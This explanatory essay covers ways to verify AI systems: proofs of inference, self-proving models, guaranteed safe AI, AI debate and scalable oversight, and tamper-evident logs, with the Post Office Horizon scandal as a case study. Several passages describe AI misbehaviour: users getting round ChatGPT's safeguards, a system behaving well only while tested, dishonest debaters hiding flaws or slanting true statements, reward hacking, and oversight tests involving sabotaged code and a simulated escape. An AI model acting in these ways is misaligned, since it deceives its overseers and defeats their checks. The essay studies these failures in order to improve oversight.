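Buyers may not know what a proof about software covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of bad faith and published an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes naming the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "verified". He thinks this matters more now that AI has made such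 proofs common. People used to assume that a verified system had interesting properties, partly because researchers would not spend years proving trivial ones.

Keles also thinks correctness is harder to define for software that is closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can specify, and a user interface to the car's seat, because no formula describes what makes a seat comfortable.

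### Proving which model gave the answer

A hospital that pays for an expensive diagnostic model might receive answers from a cheaper one without noticing. It could rule this out by running the model itself, but the supplier may want to keep the model secret, and the hospital may not have the computers. Cryptographers have developed proofs for this situation. In outline, they work as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short number computed from all its weights. Nobody can feasibly find a different model with the same fingerprint.
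2. When a query arrives, the supplier runs the model and keeps a trace of the computation, such as the list of every intermediate value.
3. The supplier rewrites the trace in a special redundant form and publishes a fingerprint of that too, so that it can't change the trace later.
4. The hospital picks a few places at random. The supplier reveals what stands there, and the hospital checks that the values match the fingerprint and follow the rules of the computation.

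The rewriting in the third step is essential. Without it, if one of a billion intermediate values were false, checking 1,000 values at random would find it about once in a million attempts. The redundant form spreads any falsehood widely. If every false claim then fails at least 10% of the possible spot checks, the chance that 200 random checks all miss the problem is at most 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a theorem showing that any proof can be put in such a form without becoming unmanageably long. The number of places to read grows so slowly that the checker's work barely increases when the computation doubles in length.

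Producing a proof takes the supplier much more work than running the model. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, although the run alone would take seconds at most. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. Leading models are much larger and run once for every word or part of a word they write, so a complete proof of a long answer would take a great deal of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explores methods that need less computation, in which the checker reads only small parts of the trace.

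Some of these proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means the checker learns only that the claim is true. Dun & Bradstreet could have used one to show that it had scored CK with the same formula it used for everyone else, without revealing the formula to her or to a court.

But a proof like this shows only which computation ran. A lender could publish the fingerprint of a model that gives each possible file a random score, then prove that this model refused an applicant. Showing that the refusal was correct would take a different kind of proof. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies interactive proofs to model evaluation, but a proved test result is only as informative as the test, and a company could choose an easy one.

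### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to supply evidence for the answer itself. They start with a verifier, a simple program that people write for one kind of question and analyse mathematically. The model gives an answer, the verifier asks it questions, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier must satisfy two conditions:

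- **Completeness:** some honest prover can always get a correct answer accepted.
- **Soundness:** no prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with probability greater than a small number *s*.

The second condition caps the false acceptance rate at *s* for every question and every model, even if the model has full information about how the verifier works. As in a risk-limiting audit, nobody has to know in advance which answers are wrong. If the verifier accepts a share *β* of a model's answers, at least a share *β* − *s* of all the model's answers must be correct.

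Their experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the largest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. It adds the numbers 4 and −5. Anyone can check that 18 divides both numbers and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. This certificate combines two facts using multipliers, much as the workshop's did.

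The model learned either by imitating conversations that the verifier had accepted or by being rewarded whenever the verifier accepted. With the best method, it proved 96% of its answers, according to a summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. For the other 4%, the user knows she has no proof and can try again. This is much safer than rewarding a model for persuading people, as Wen's experiments did, because wrong answers are almost never rewarded.

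The guarantee depends on the verifier carrying out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers what happens when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. If a procedure lets through 1% of wrong answers, but a tired reviewer skips it and approves the answer in one case out of ten, she will let through about 11% of wrong answers.

A larger restriction is that somebody must be able to write the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day want to include tasks that nobody can specify exactly, by training the verifier on examples that people have labelled right or wrong. This extends the method to many more tasks, but it gives up a guarantee that covers every possible question. Researchers have to measure how often a learned verifier accepts wrong answers, and for tasks beyond human expertise they may have no reliable labels to measure it with.

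### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would require certificates for what an AI system does in the world. It combines three components to produce them, without anyone having to understand how the AI system itself works. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

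They argue that tests alone are not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. Other branches of engineering became safer by developing theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better understanding eventually reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

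For a hypothetical insulin pump, the specification might be that the patient's blood sugar must not fall below 4 units. In the world model, one dose of insulin lowers it by at most 2. At a reading of 7, the verifier can therefore prove that a dose is safe, because the level will stay at 5 or above. But the world model leaves out exercise. If the patient then goes for a long run, which lowers the level by another 2, it can drop to 3 even though the proof was valid.

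The verifier seems to have advanced the most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in automated theorem proving to make verification much easier, and the proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries support that prediction. But those projects described processors, which engineers design to follow written rules. Nobody has a comparable description of a patient's body or a national economy.

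Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. This is one of their replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that someone has proved safe will really be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of one in 10,000, that bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as plans get longer, and people can estimate *ε* only from experience or judgement.

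The model can also allow for a range of possibilities without predicting which will occur. The pump's designers could require each dose to be safe whether or not the patient exercises. The verifier would then permit a dose only at a reading of 8 or above, and a patient who stays at home with a reading of 7.5 would go without insulin that would have been safe for her. Widening the range makes the proof more trustworthy but the system less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable.

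They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work. If so, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that such models cannot exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them. An accurate world model written by a superhuman system might be as hard to audit as the system itself.

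Their last reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A hospital that relies on a trial also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. Explicit assumptions are better, provided somebody can judge them. A doctor who read the pump's model could notice that it omits exercise. The requirement to be understandable now applies to the world model instead of the AI system, and people know at least something about what that model describes.

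### Writing down harm and fairness

Even a perfect world model would not settle what the specification should require. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid the first difficulty, but it would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

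People can write specifications for fairness, but they can't agree on one. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants from one district would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 from another. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 140 people. It gives equal treatment to everyone who would repay, but its approval rates are 80% and 60%. To equalise the rates at 70%, it would have to refuse ten people in the first district who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. A verifier could certify that either policy meets the corresponding definition of fairness, but it could not determine which definition the lender ought to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such choices are not technical, and say that society should ideally settle its risk criteria through collective deliberation.

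Their practical answer is to specify less, using rules as proxies for harm instead of defining it. Self-driving cars can have rules about speed and distance, and a system that designs medicines can have a limit on their toxicity. Engineers already prove similar properties of aircraft controllers and medical devices.

A legislator could require proof that changing only an applicant's sex never changes their credit score. Unlike an applicant's own what-if test, the proof would cover every possible file. It would be a real safeguard, and people could understand exactly what it means, but like the what-if test, it would miss a model that penalises career breaks.

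## Debates between AI systems before a less able judge

A certificate requires an exact definition of a right answer, and nobody can write one for harm or for the best treatment of a particular patient. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a procedure that needs only a person who can tell which of two arguments is better. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things.

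"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She might not have thought of either fact, but she can understand why each one matters.

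Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Developers would reward the winner of each debate, in the hope that the systems learn to be honest because honesty wins. This depends on the researchers' central claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

### One step out of a thousand

An invented shipping company wants to know whether a cargo ship can sail for 1,000 hours without refuelling. One AI system, the proposer, calculates the fuel level hour by hour and says that 40 tonnes will be left at the end. Another, the challenger, says the tank will be empty. At five minutes a step, a judge would need more than 80 hours to check the whole calculation. The debate lets her check far less:

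1. The proposer states the fuel level after every 100 hours. The challenger accepts the figure for hour 400 but disputes the one for hour 500.
2. The proposer states the level after every ten hours in between. The challenger accepts hour 430 and disputes hour 440.
3. The proposer states the level for each of those ten hours. The challenger accepts hour 436 and disputes hour 437.

The judge now checks only how the proposer got from hour 436 to hour 437. She finds that the proposer assumed calm water although the forecast shows a storm, so the challenger wins.

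If the final figure is wrong, the fuel level must go from correct to incorrect at some hour, and a good enough challenger will find that hour. If every figure is right, a challenger that disputes the result will lose, because any hour it picks will pass the check. Six more rounds would be enough for a calculation of a billion steps, and the judge would still check only one step.

The judge makes a single check instead of approving 1,000 steps, which solves much of the problem of length. But she may get that check wrong more often than an ordinary one, because a challenger with no valid objection can steer her to the step she is most likely to misjudge.

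### What the theorem assumes

A judge who only checks finished answers is limited to questions whose solutions are easy to verify, such as sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues showed that debate, like interactive proofs, could let her judge any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory. One such question is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. The debaters can settle it by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

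The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge always decides the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and listed many reasons why real debates might fall short. For example, people tend to accept conclusions they already believe, and some judgements require weighing many pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues also expected readers to be uneasy that, in a dispute about advanced mathematics, a judge might have to decide whether one statement follows from three others without knowing what half the words mean.

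### When neither side can find the flaw

The shipping debate worked because the challenger knew where the mistake was. Suppose instead that the challenger has learned from thousands of similar voyages that the ship will run out of fuel, but can't tell which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. In each round it has to guess which part contains the mistake, with a one in ten chance of being right, so its chance of being right in all three rounds is one in a thousand. If it guesses wrong in any round, the judge checks a sound step and rules for the proposer.

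Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but not which one.

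They don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because she could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics problems in their experiments. A dishonest debater could repeatedly pick claims that would support the wrong answer and that each had a roughly even chance of being true. The result looked like an honest argument, and even the debater didn't know which parts were false.

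An honest debater may also have to give a long argument. An expert can be rightly confident of an answer because she has seen many similar cases, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano think this is common. It would presumably be even more common for a system that has learned patterns no human expert knows.

In the shipping example, a flawed argument now survives 99.9% of debates, and a sound one survives them all. Surviving is therefore very weak evidence that an argument is sound, multiplying the odds by only about 1.001. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad step, the judge would need to check 950 of the 1,000 steps at random. Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding one of them.

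### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, still divides its argument into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be right. The prover then chooses one part for further debate and must say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the error it exposes.

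Suppose again that one of the ship's 1,000 steps is wrong and neither system can identify it. The estimator rates the overall claim as almost certainly false and gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent, because one wrong part makes the whole claim false. In the next round it gives each smaller part 99%, and in the last round each single step 99.9%. The judge checks the step that the prover has chosen and will almost certainly find it sound. But the estimate for that step was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where neither system can find it.

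However, the estimator could give the same answers if all 1,000 steps were right, and an honest prover would also earn almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. If a tiny doubt about each part of an argument is enough to reverse its conclusion, their protocol cannot tell whether the argument is sound or flawed, so it rejects it in either case. This is meant to encourage the prover to look for a more robust argument.

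They define sturdiness with a number *ρ*. If the chance of error in each part is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*. For ten parts that must all be right, *ρ* is 10. Their example of a sturdier argument is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 400 of 600 studies find that it works, the majority disappears only if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong, so *ρ* is 4. To deny the majority, an estimator would have to assign each favourable study about a 25% chance of being wrong, and an honest prover could show that this was far too high.

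Training also takes fewer debates when arguments are sturdier. With ten parts and three rounds, the older kind of debate might need about 1,000 attempts before a random choice exposed a single flaw. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed grows like *ρ*³, which is 64 when *ρ* is 4, ignoring constant factors.

The guarantee still holds only if at least one sturdy argument exists and the prover can find it and answer every question that comes up in it. The judge must be right about the final step, and training must reach the point where neither system can do better by changing its strategy. Even then, the guarantee applies to rewards averaged over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

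The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its computation grows by at least a factor of eight with each additional part into which an argument is divided. Splitting an argument in two and debating for ten rounds would therefore take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to split it into ten and debate for three, though both would cover about 1,000 steps.

The original proof defined sturdiness incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error, and a revised version appeared in July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use Lean for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

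### Debate compared with a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer, and there is no second AI to argue against it.

Irving and colleagues started with a simpler test, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them and the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, accuracy was 74.4%. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so every pixel the judge received was accurate.

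Later experiments used language models and often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In some, including a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and debate could beat consultancy because the debaters brought out the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to mathematics, programming and logic, where a weak judge may lack skill as well as facts, and found that debate's advantage was smaller. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which summarises this history, returned to subjects in which researchers can verify the answers and found that debate helped.

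*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease before and after hearing either a debate between AI systems or a single AI adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. The difference was larger for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with debate and fell by 7.5 with the adviser. Many of them had been right at first, and an adviser arguing for a false claim could persuade them without being challenged.

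AI judges don't always benefit in the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally accurate after debate and after consultancy. The researchers also instructed some copies to start from well-founded beliefs and others from mistaken ones. Debate made the copies with well-founded beliefs 2 to 8 points more accurate and those with mistaken beliefs 5 to 9 points less accurate. Each copy apparently used what it heard from both sides to support what it already believed, much as Irving and colleagues had feared people would.

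Debate may be more useful in training. A single model rewarded for human approval can learn to mislead its graders, and an opponent rewarded for exposing this might prevent it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on the verdicts of a weaker model that was kept fixed. It reports that the strong model did less reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task properly.

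These results are more encouraging when the judge lacks facts than when she lacks ability, because a debater can quote a passage and she can read it for herself. When a system exceeds human expertise, the judge will often lack the ability she needs.

### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. In most debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, or rely heavily on first impressions, while keeping to the facts of the story.

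The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick also swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in a typical debate might be smaller. But they did not train the debaters to find what works best on people, and debaters trained that way might have a larger effect.

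Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is 52%, little better than chance. But the study used only four stories and kept the same order in every debate about a given story, so part of the gap may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. This fits the idea behind the shipping debate, which ends with something the judge can check herself, but it doesn't prove that telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would help.

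Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges and taking a majority vote. If 21 judges make mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. But if the same trick or speaking order lowers each judge's accuracy to 41%, the majority will be right only about 20% of the time. Extra judges help only if most of them are more likely to be right than wrong.

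### A stronger debater and a weaker judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. Each AI model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it judged debates and how well it misled judges.

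More capable models were better judges, but on the main set of questions they were no better at persuading a judge. This is good news because it suggests that an opponent can cancel out much of a debater's growing skill. On one of the other three sets of questions, however, more capable models were hardly better at judging either.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. They allowed a weak trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time.

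The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other tests, which were finding a secret enemy in a party game, spotting sabotaged code and preventing a simulated escape. Debate appears to do better only because a judge who tosses a coin will pick the right debater half the time, whereas an overseer acting at random would almost never succeed in the other tests. A verdict that is right 51.7% of the time raises even odds to just 1.07 to 1, which makes it about as useful as approval from a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

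The figure is a projection from models available by early 2025, which were instructed, but not trained, to debate. Better training could change it considerably. Even so, a regulator should ask how much weaker the judge was than the debaters in any test of a debate system, because good results with a small gap may not carry over to a larger one.

### Whether AI models can do the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected developers to train models to predict their verdicts. This requires models that can judge well when no test or proof can decide the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this ability using proposals for AI safety research.

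Baig and colleagues had an AI model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each set, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice on these pairs 77% of the time.

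The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others, including some of the best at other tasks, did about as well as chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had given a considered opinion, because the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had little opportunity to think or search.

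Like Microsoft's diagnosis exam, TASTE measures agreement with experts. A low score is good evidence that a model can't yet stand in for these researchers as a judge, but a model with superhuman judgment of research might also score low.

### What jurors do with technical disputes

Courts have long asked people without expertise to decide between experts. An American jury may have to decide whether one company's chip infringes another's patent after hearing two engineers contradict each other. Irving and colleagues thought that studying when such arguments lead to the truth could help people design AI debates.

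A trial differs from an AI debate in ways that affect how far the verdict can be trusted. The two companies have opposing interests, and each chooses its own lawyers and experts. Developers would probably use two copies of the same model as debaters so that neither is stronger, but the copies are then likely to miss the same things.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, each AI system chooses which answer to defend, and both can choose the same one. Unlike a lawyer, who must argue for her client even when the client is wrong, a system doesn't have to defend a wrong answer, which removes a reason to lie. But if the systems agree from the start, neither challenges the answer.

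Courts also rely on more than argument. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges in the United States have had to check that an expert's methods are reliable before letting the jury hear the evidence. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that professional judges often rely on intuition, and suggest borrowing a remedy proposed for courts, a checklist that makes the judge consider each factor before deciding.

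Jurors usually give no reasons for their verdict. An appeal court can ask whether the trial followed the rules and whether reasonable jurors could have reached that verdict on the evidence, but it doesn't normally ask why they believed one engineer over another. People accept verdicts without reasons partly because they accept the procedure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of law's authority to open and accountable public institutions. A company can't gain that authority just by having two of its own models argue.

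### "The claim survived challenge" as a reason

Suppose a public agency denies a man a disability benefit after an AI debate ends with the conclusion that he can do office work. The agency writes to him that a second AI system challenged this conclusion and failed.

The value of the challenge depends on the debate's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong conclusions that survive it. If the challenger finds 90% of flaws and the judge recognises 80% of those, 28% of wrong conclusions survive. If right conclusions always survive, surviving the debate multiplies the odds that the agency's conclusion is right by about 3.6. If the argument is so obfuscated that neither system can follow it, nearly every wrong conclusion survives, and the letter gives the man almost no evidence that the agency's conclusion is right.

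Even a low false acceptance rate measures only how the procedure performs overall, not whether it worked in a particular person's case. Similarly, knowing that a laboratory is usually accurate gives a patient reason to believe a test result, but doesn't help the patient notice that the sample came from someone else. A court that asks for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, as the EU's highest court did in CK's case, would want to know more than that the decision was challenged.

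The record of the debate could give him much more. Suppose the last point in dispute was whether he can sit for two hours, and the winning system relied on a medical report from March. He knows he had an operation in May and can now sit for only 20 minutes, so he can contest that point without understanding how the system assessed the rest of his file. A debate that narrows a complicated decision to one checkable fact could help him more than a general explanation or a long list of factors.

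But the debate follows only one line of argument. If his strongest objection is that his painkillers make him too drowsy to work, and neither system mentioned them, the record will not show that anything is missing. He needs to be able to add the objection and have the agency decide again. The agency could then say that its conclusion had held up against his objection, provided that someone able to judge the answer to that objection had considered it.

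An appeal court could use the record to check whether the winning system answered each objection and whether the facts it cited were true. It could also order the same debate again with the speaking order reversed, which is impossible with a jury. If the verdict changed, the court would have good reason to send the case back.

Reading the record would still not show why the systems presented these arguments rather than others. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove that in one form of debate a system can keep winning while slightly biasing its statements to serve another purpose. Each bias can be too small to affect the verdict, but what the statements convey adds up over many rounds. Even if every verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true statements the judge hears. For example, a benefits agency's system could win every time with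 medical evidence and never mention that the agency had missed its own deadline.

The court could reduce this danger by letting the man's lawyer direct the challenger, or use a system from another developer. The challenger would then work for someone who wants to win the case, as an expert witness does. The lawyer would not need to know as much as the system that made the decision, but she would need enough time and computing power to search for objections, and a judge who could recognise a good one.

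## Records and logs: the Post Office Horizon system and the EU AI Act

Sub-postmasters run local British post offices under contract. Their accounts came from Horizon, a computer system that the Post Office introduced around 2000 and the technology company Fujitsu ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often brought the prosecution itself. In the 2000s, a lawyer defending a sub-postmaster against a charge of theft needed records that only the Post Office could order. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

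Horizon kept an extensive audit trail, but it rarely helped the accused, although an audit trail should help in such cases because it lets someone establish what happened.

### What Horizon recorded and who could read it

The High Court examined Horizon in a case that 555 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. The judge, Fraser (2019), explains in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that each branch was supposed to begin every four- or five-week trading period with cash and stock that matched Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated what should be left at the end. If the branch had less, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster's carelessness or dishonesty, while the claimants blamed the software.

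An investigator needed several kinds of record to find out who was right, and different people controlled them. A sub-postmaster could print recent transactions but could not see whether a fault had produced one of them. Fujitsu held the full archive. The Post Office could order extracts, and the sub-postmasters and the Post Office argued in court about whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged such requests. Fujitsu's engineers also kept a list of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing.

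Even people with access could misread the data. In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire paid a phone bill of £76.09, but the connection failed and Horizon automatically reversed the payment. In the data that Post Office investigators normally used, the sub-postmaster appeared to have made the reversal. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, learned from Fujitsu that the system had made it, and warned in 2013 that colleagues might misinterpret the same data when they gave evidence in prosecutions.

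A complete log can also record things that never happened. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, and so showed a shortfall of £24,000. Each entry looked normal, so anyone who trusted the log would have concluded that the money was missing.

Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls many times. The two sides' expert witnesses agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Until 2015, the log for the most powerful staff accounts showed when somebody logged on and off but not what they did in between.

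### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule because lawyers found it hard to apply to complex systems. Courts went back to presuming that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The prosecution still had to prove the theft, but a defendant who blamed Horizon first had to produce some evidence of a fault. Fujitsu held the best evidence, in its archive and its list of errors.

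Sub-postmasters faced a similar problem in civil cases. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall. The judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He couldn't, and had to pay about £26,000 plus legal costs of about £321,000.

The presumption can often be wrong in court even if the system is nearly always right, because courts don't see a random selection of accounts. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their books once a month, and that the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, or 12 a year. If thieves cause another 12, half of the people the Post Office accuses will be innocent, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time.

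A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate. Some records of Horizon's problems nearly disappeared. In 2013 staff began weekly calls to share reports of faults, and the barrister Simon Clarke soon warned the Post Office that someone had ordered the minutes destroyed.

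Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024 but did not change the presumption. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, which was still law when the call for evidence closed. The ministry wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs.

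Lawyers and computer scientists working with the barrister Paul Marshall had already proposed that anyone who relies on a computer system in court should first disclose its known errors, its audits and the changes made to it. Such disclosure would have helped the sub-postmasters a great deal, because Fujitsu had a list of errors to disclose. It would help less with a large learned model, because developers can measure how often the model is wrong but usually can't list the cases in which it will be wrong.

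### Making a record hard to alter

To reconstruct an AI decision, an investigator needs the input, the exact version of the model, the operator's instructions and settings, any documents the system looked up, each action it took, and the output. She also needs to know who approved the result, when, and what information that person had. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the log should also include the random numbers used. If the log omits the model version, she may rerun the case on a newer model and learn nothing about the old one.

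She also has to know that nobody has altered the record. One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short fingerprint computed from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint.

Suppose a lender's log contains three credit scores. A toy rule for computing each entry's fingerprint is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new score and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the calculation uses 0. The last column shows what happens if the lender later changes the first score from 560 to 610.

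| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 610 |
| 2 | 655 | 575 | 925 |
| 3 | 615 | 640 | 090 |

If the lender gave the last fingerprint, 640, to a regulator that day, the regulator can later recalculate the chain, get 090 and know that the log has changed. The outside copy is essential, because a lender that controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after changing an entry. The regulator needs only one short number a day, which reveals nothing about the customers.

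The lender could easily cheat the toy rule by also changing the third score to 165, which would make the chain end in 640 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that produces a given fingerprint.

Hash chains would have done little for the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu already protected Horizon's archive with checksums, as its staff told courts. A matching checksum is good evidence that nobody has changed a file since it entered the archive. But Dalmellington's file would have passed that check with all four transfers in it, and so would a file containing a transaction that an engineer had inserted before it was archived. A digital signature on each entry could have shown whose account created it, provided that staff could not use the sub-postmaster's account.

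### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. It divides this duty between the developer and the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
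| 26 | Organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents |

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Banks may keep the logs among the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 describes what the logs must contain mostly by their purpose. They must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hash chains, so a developer can comply with a log that its own staff could rewrite.

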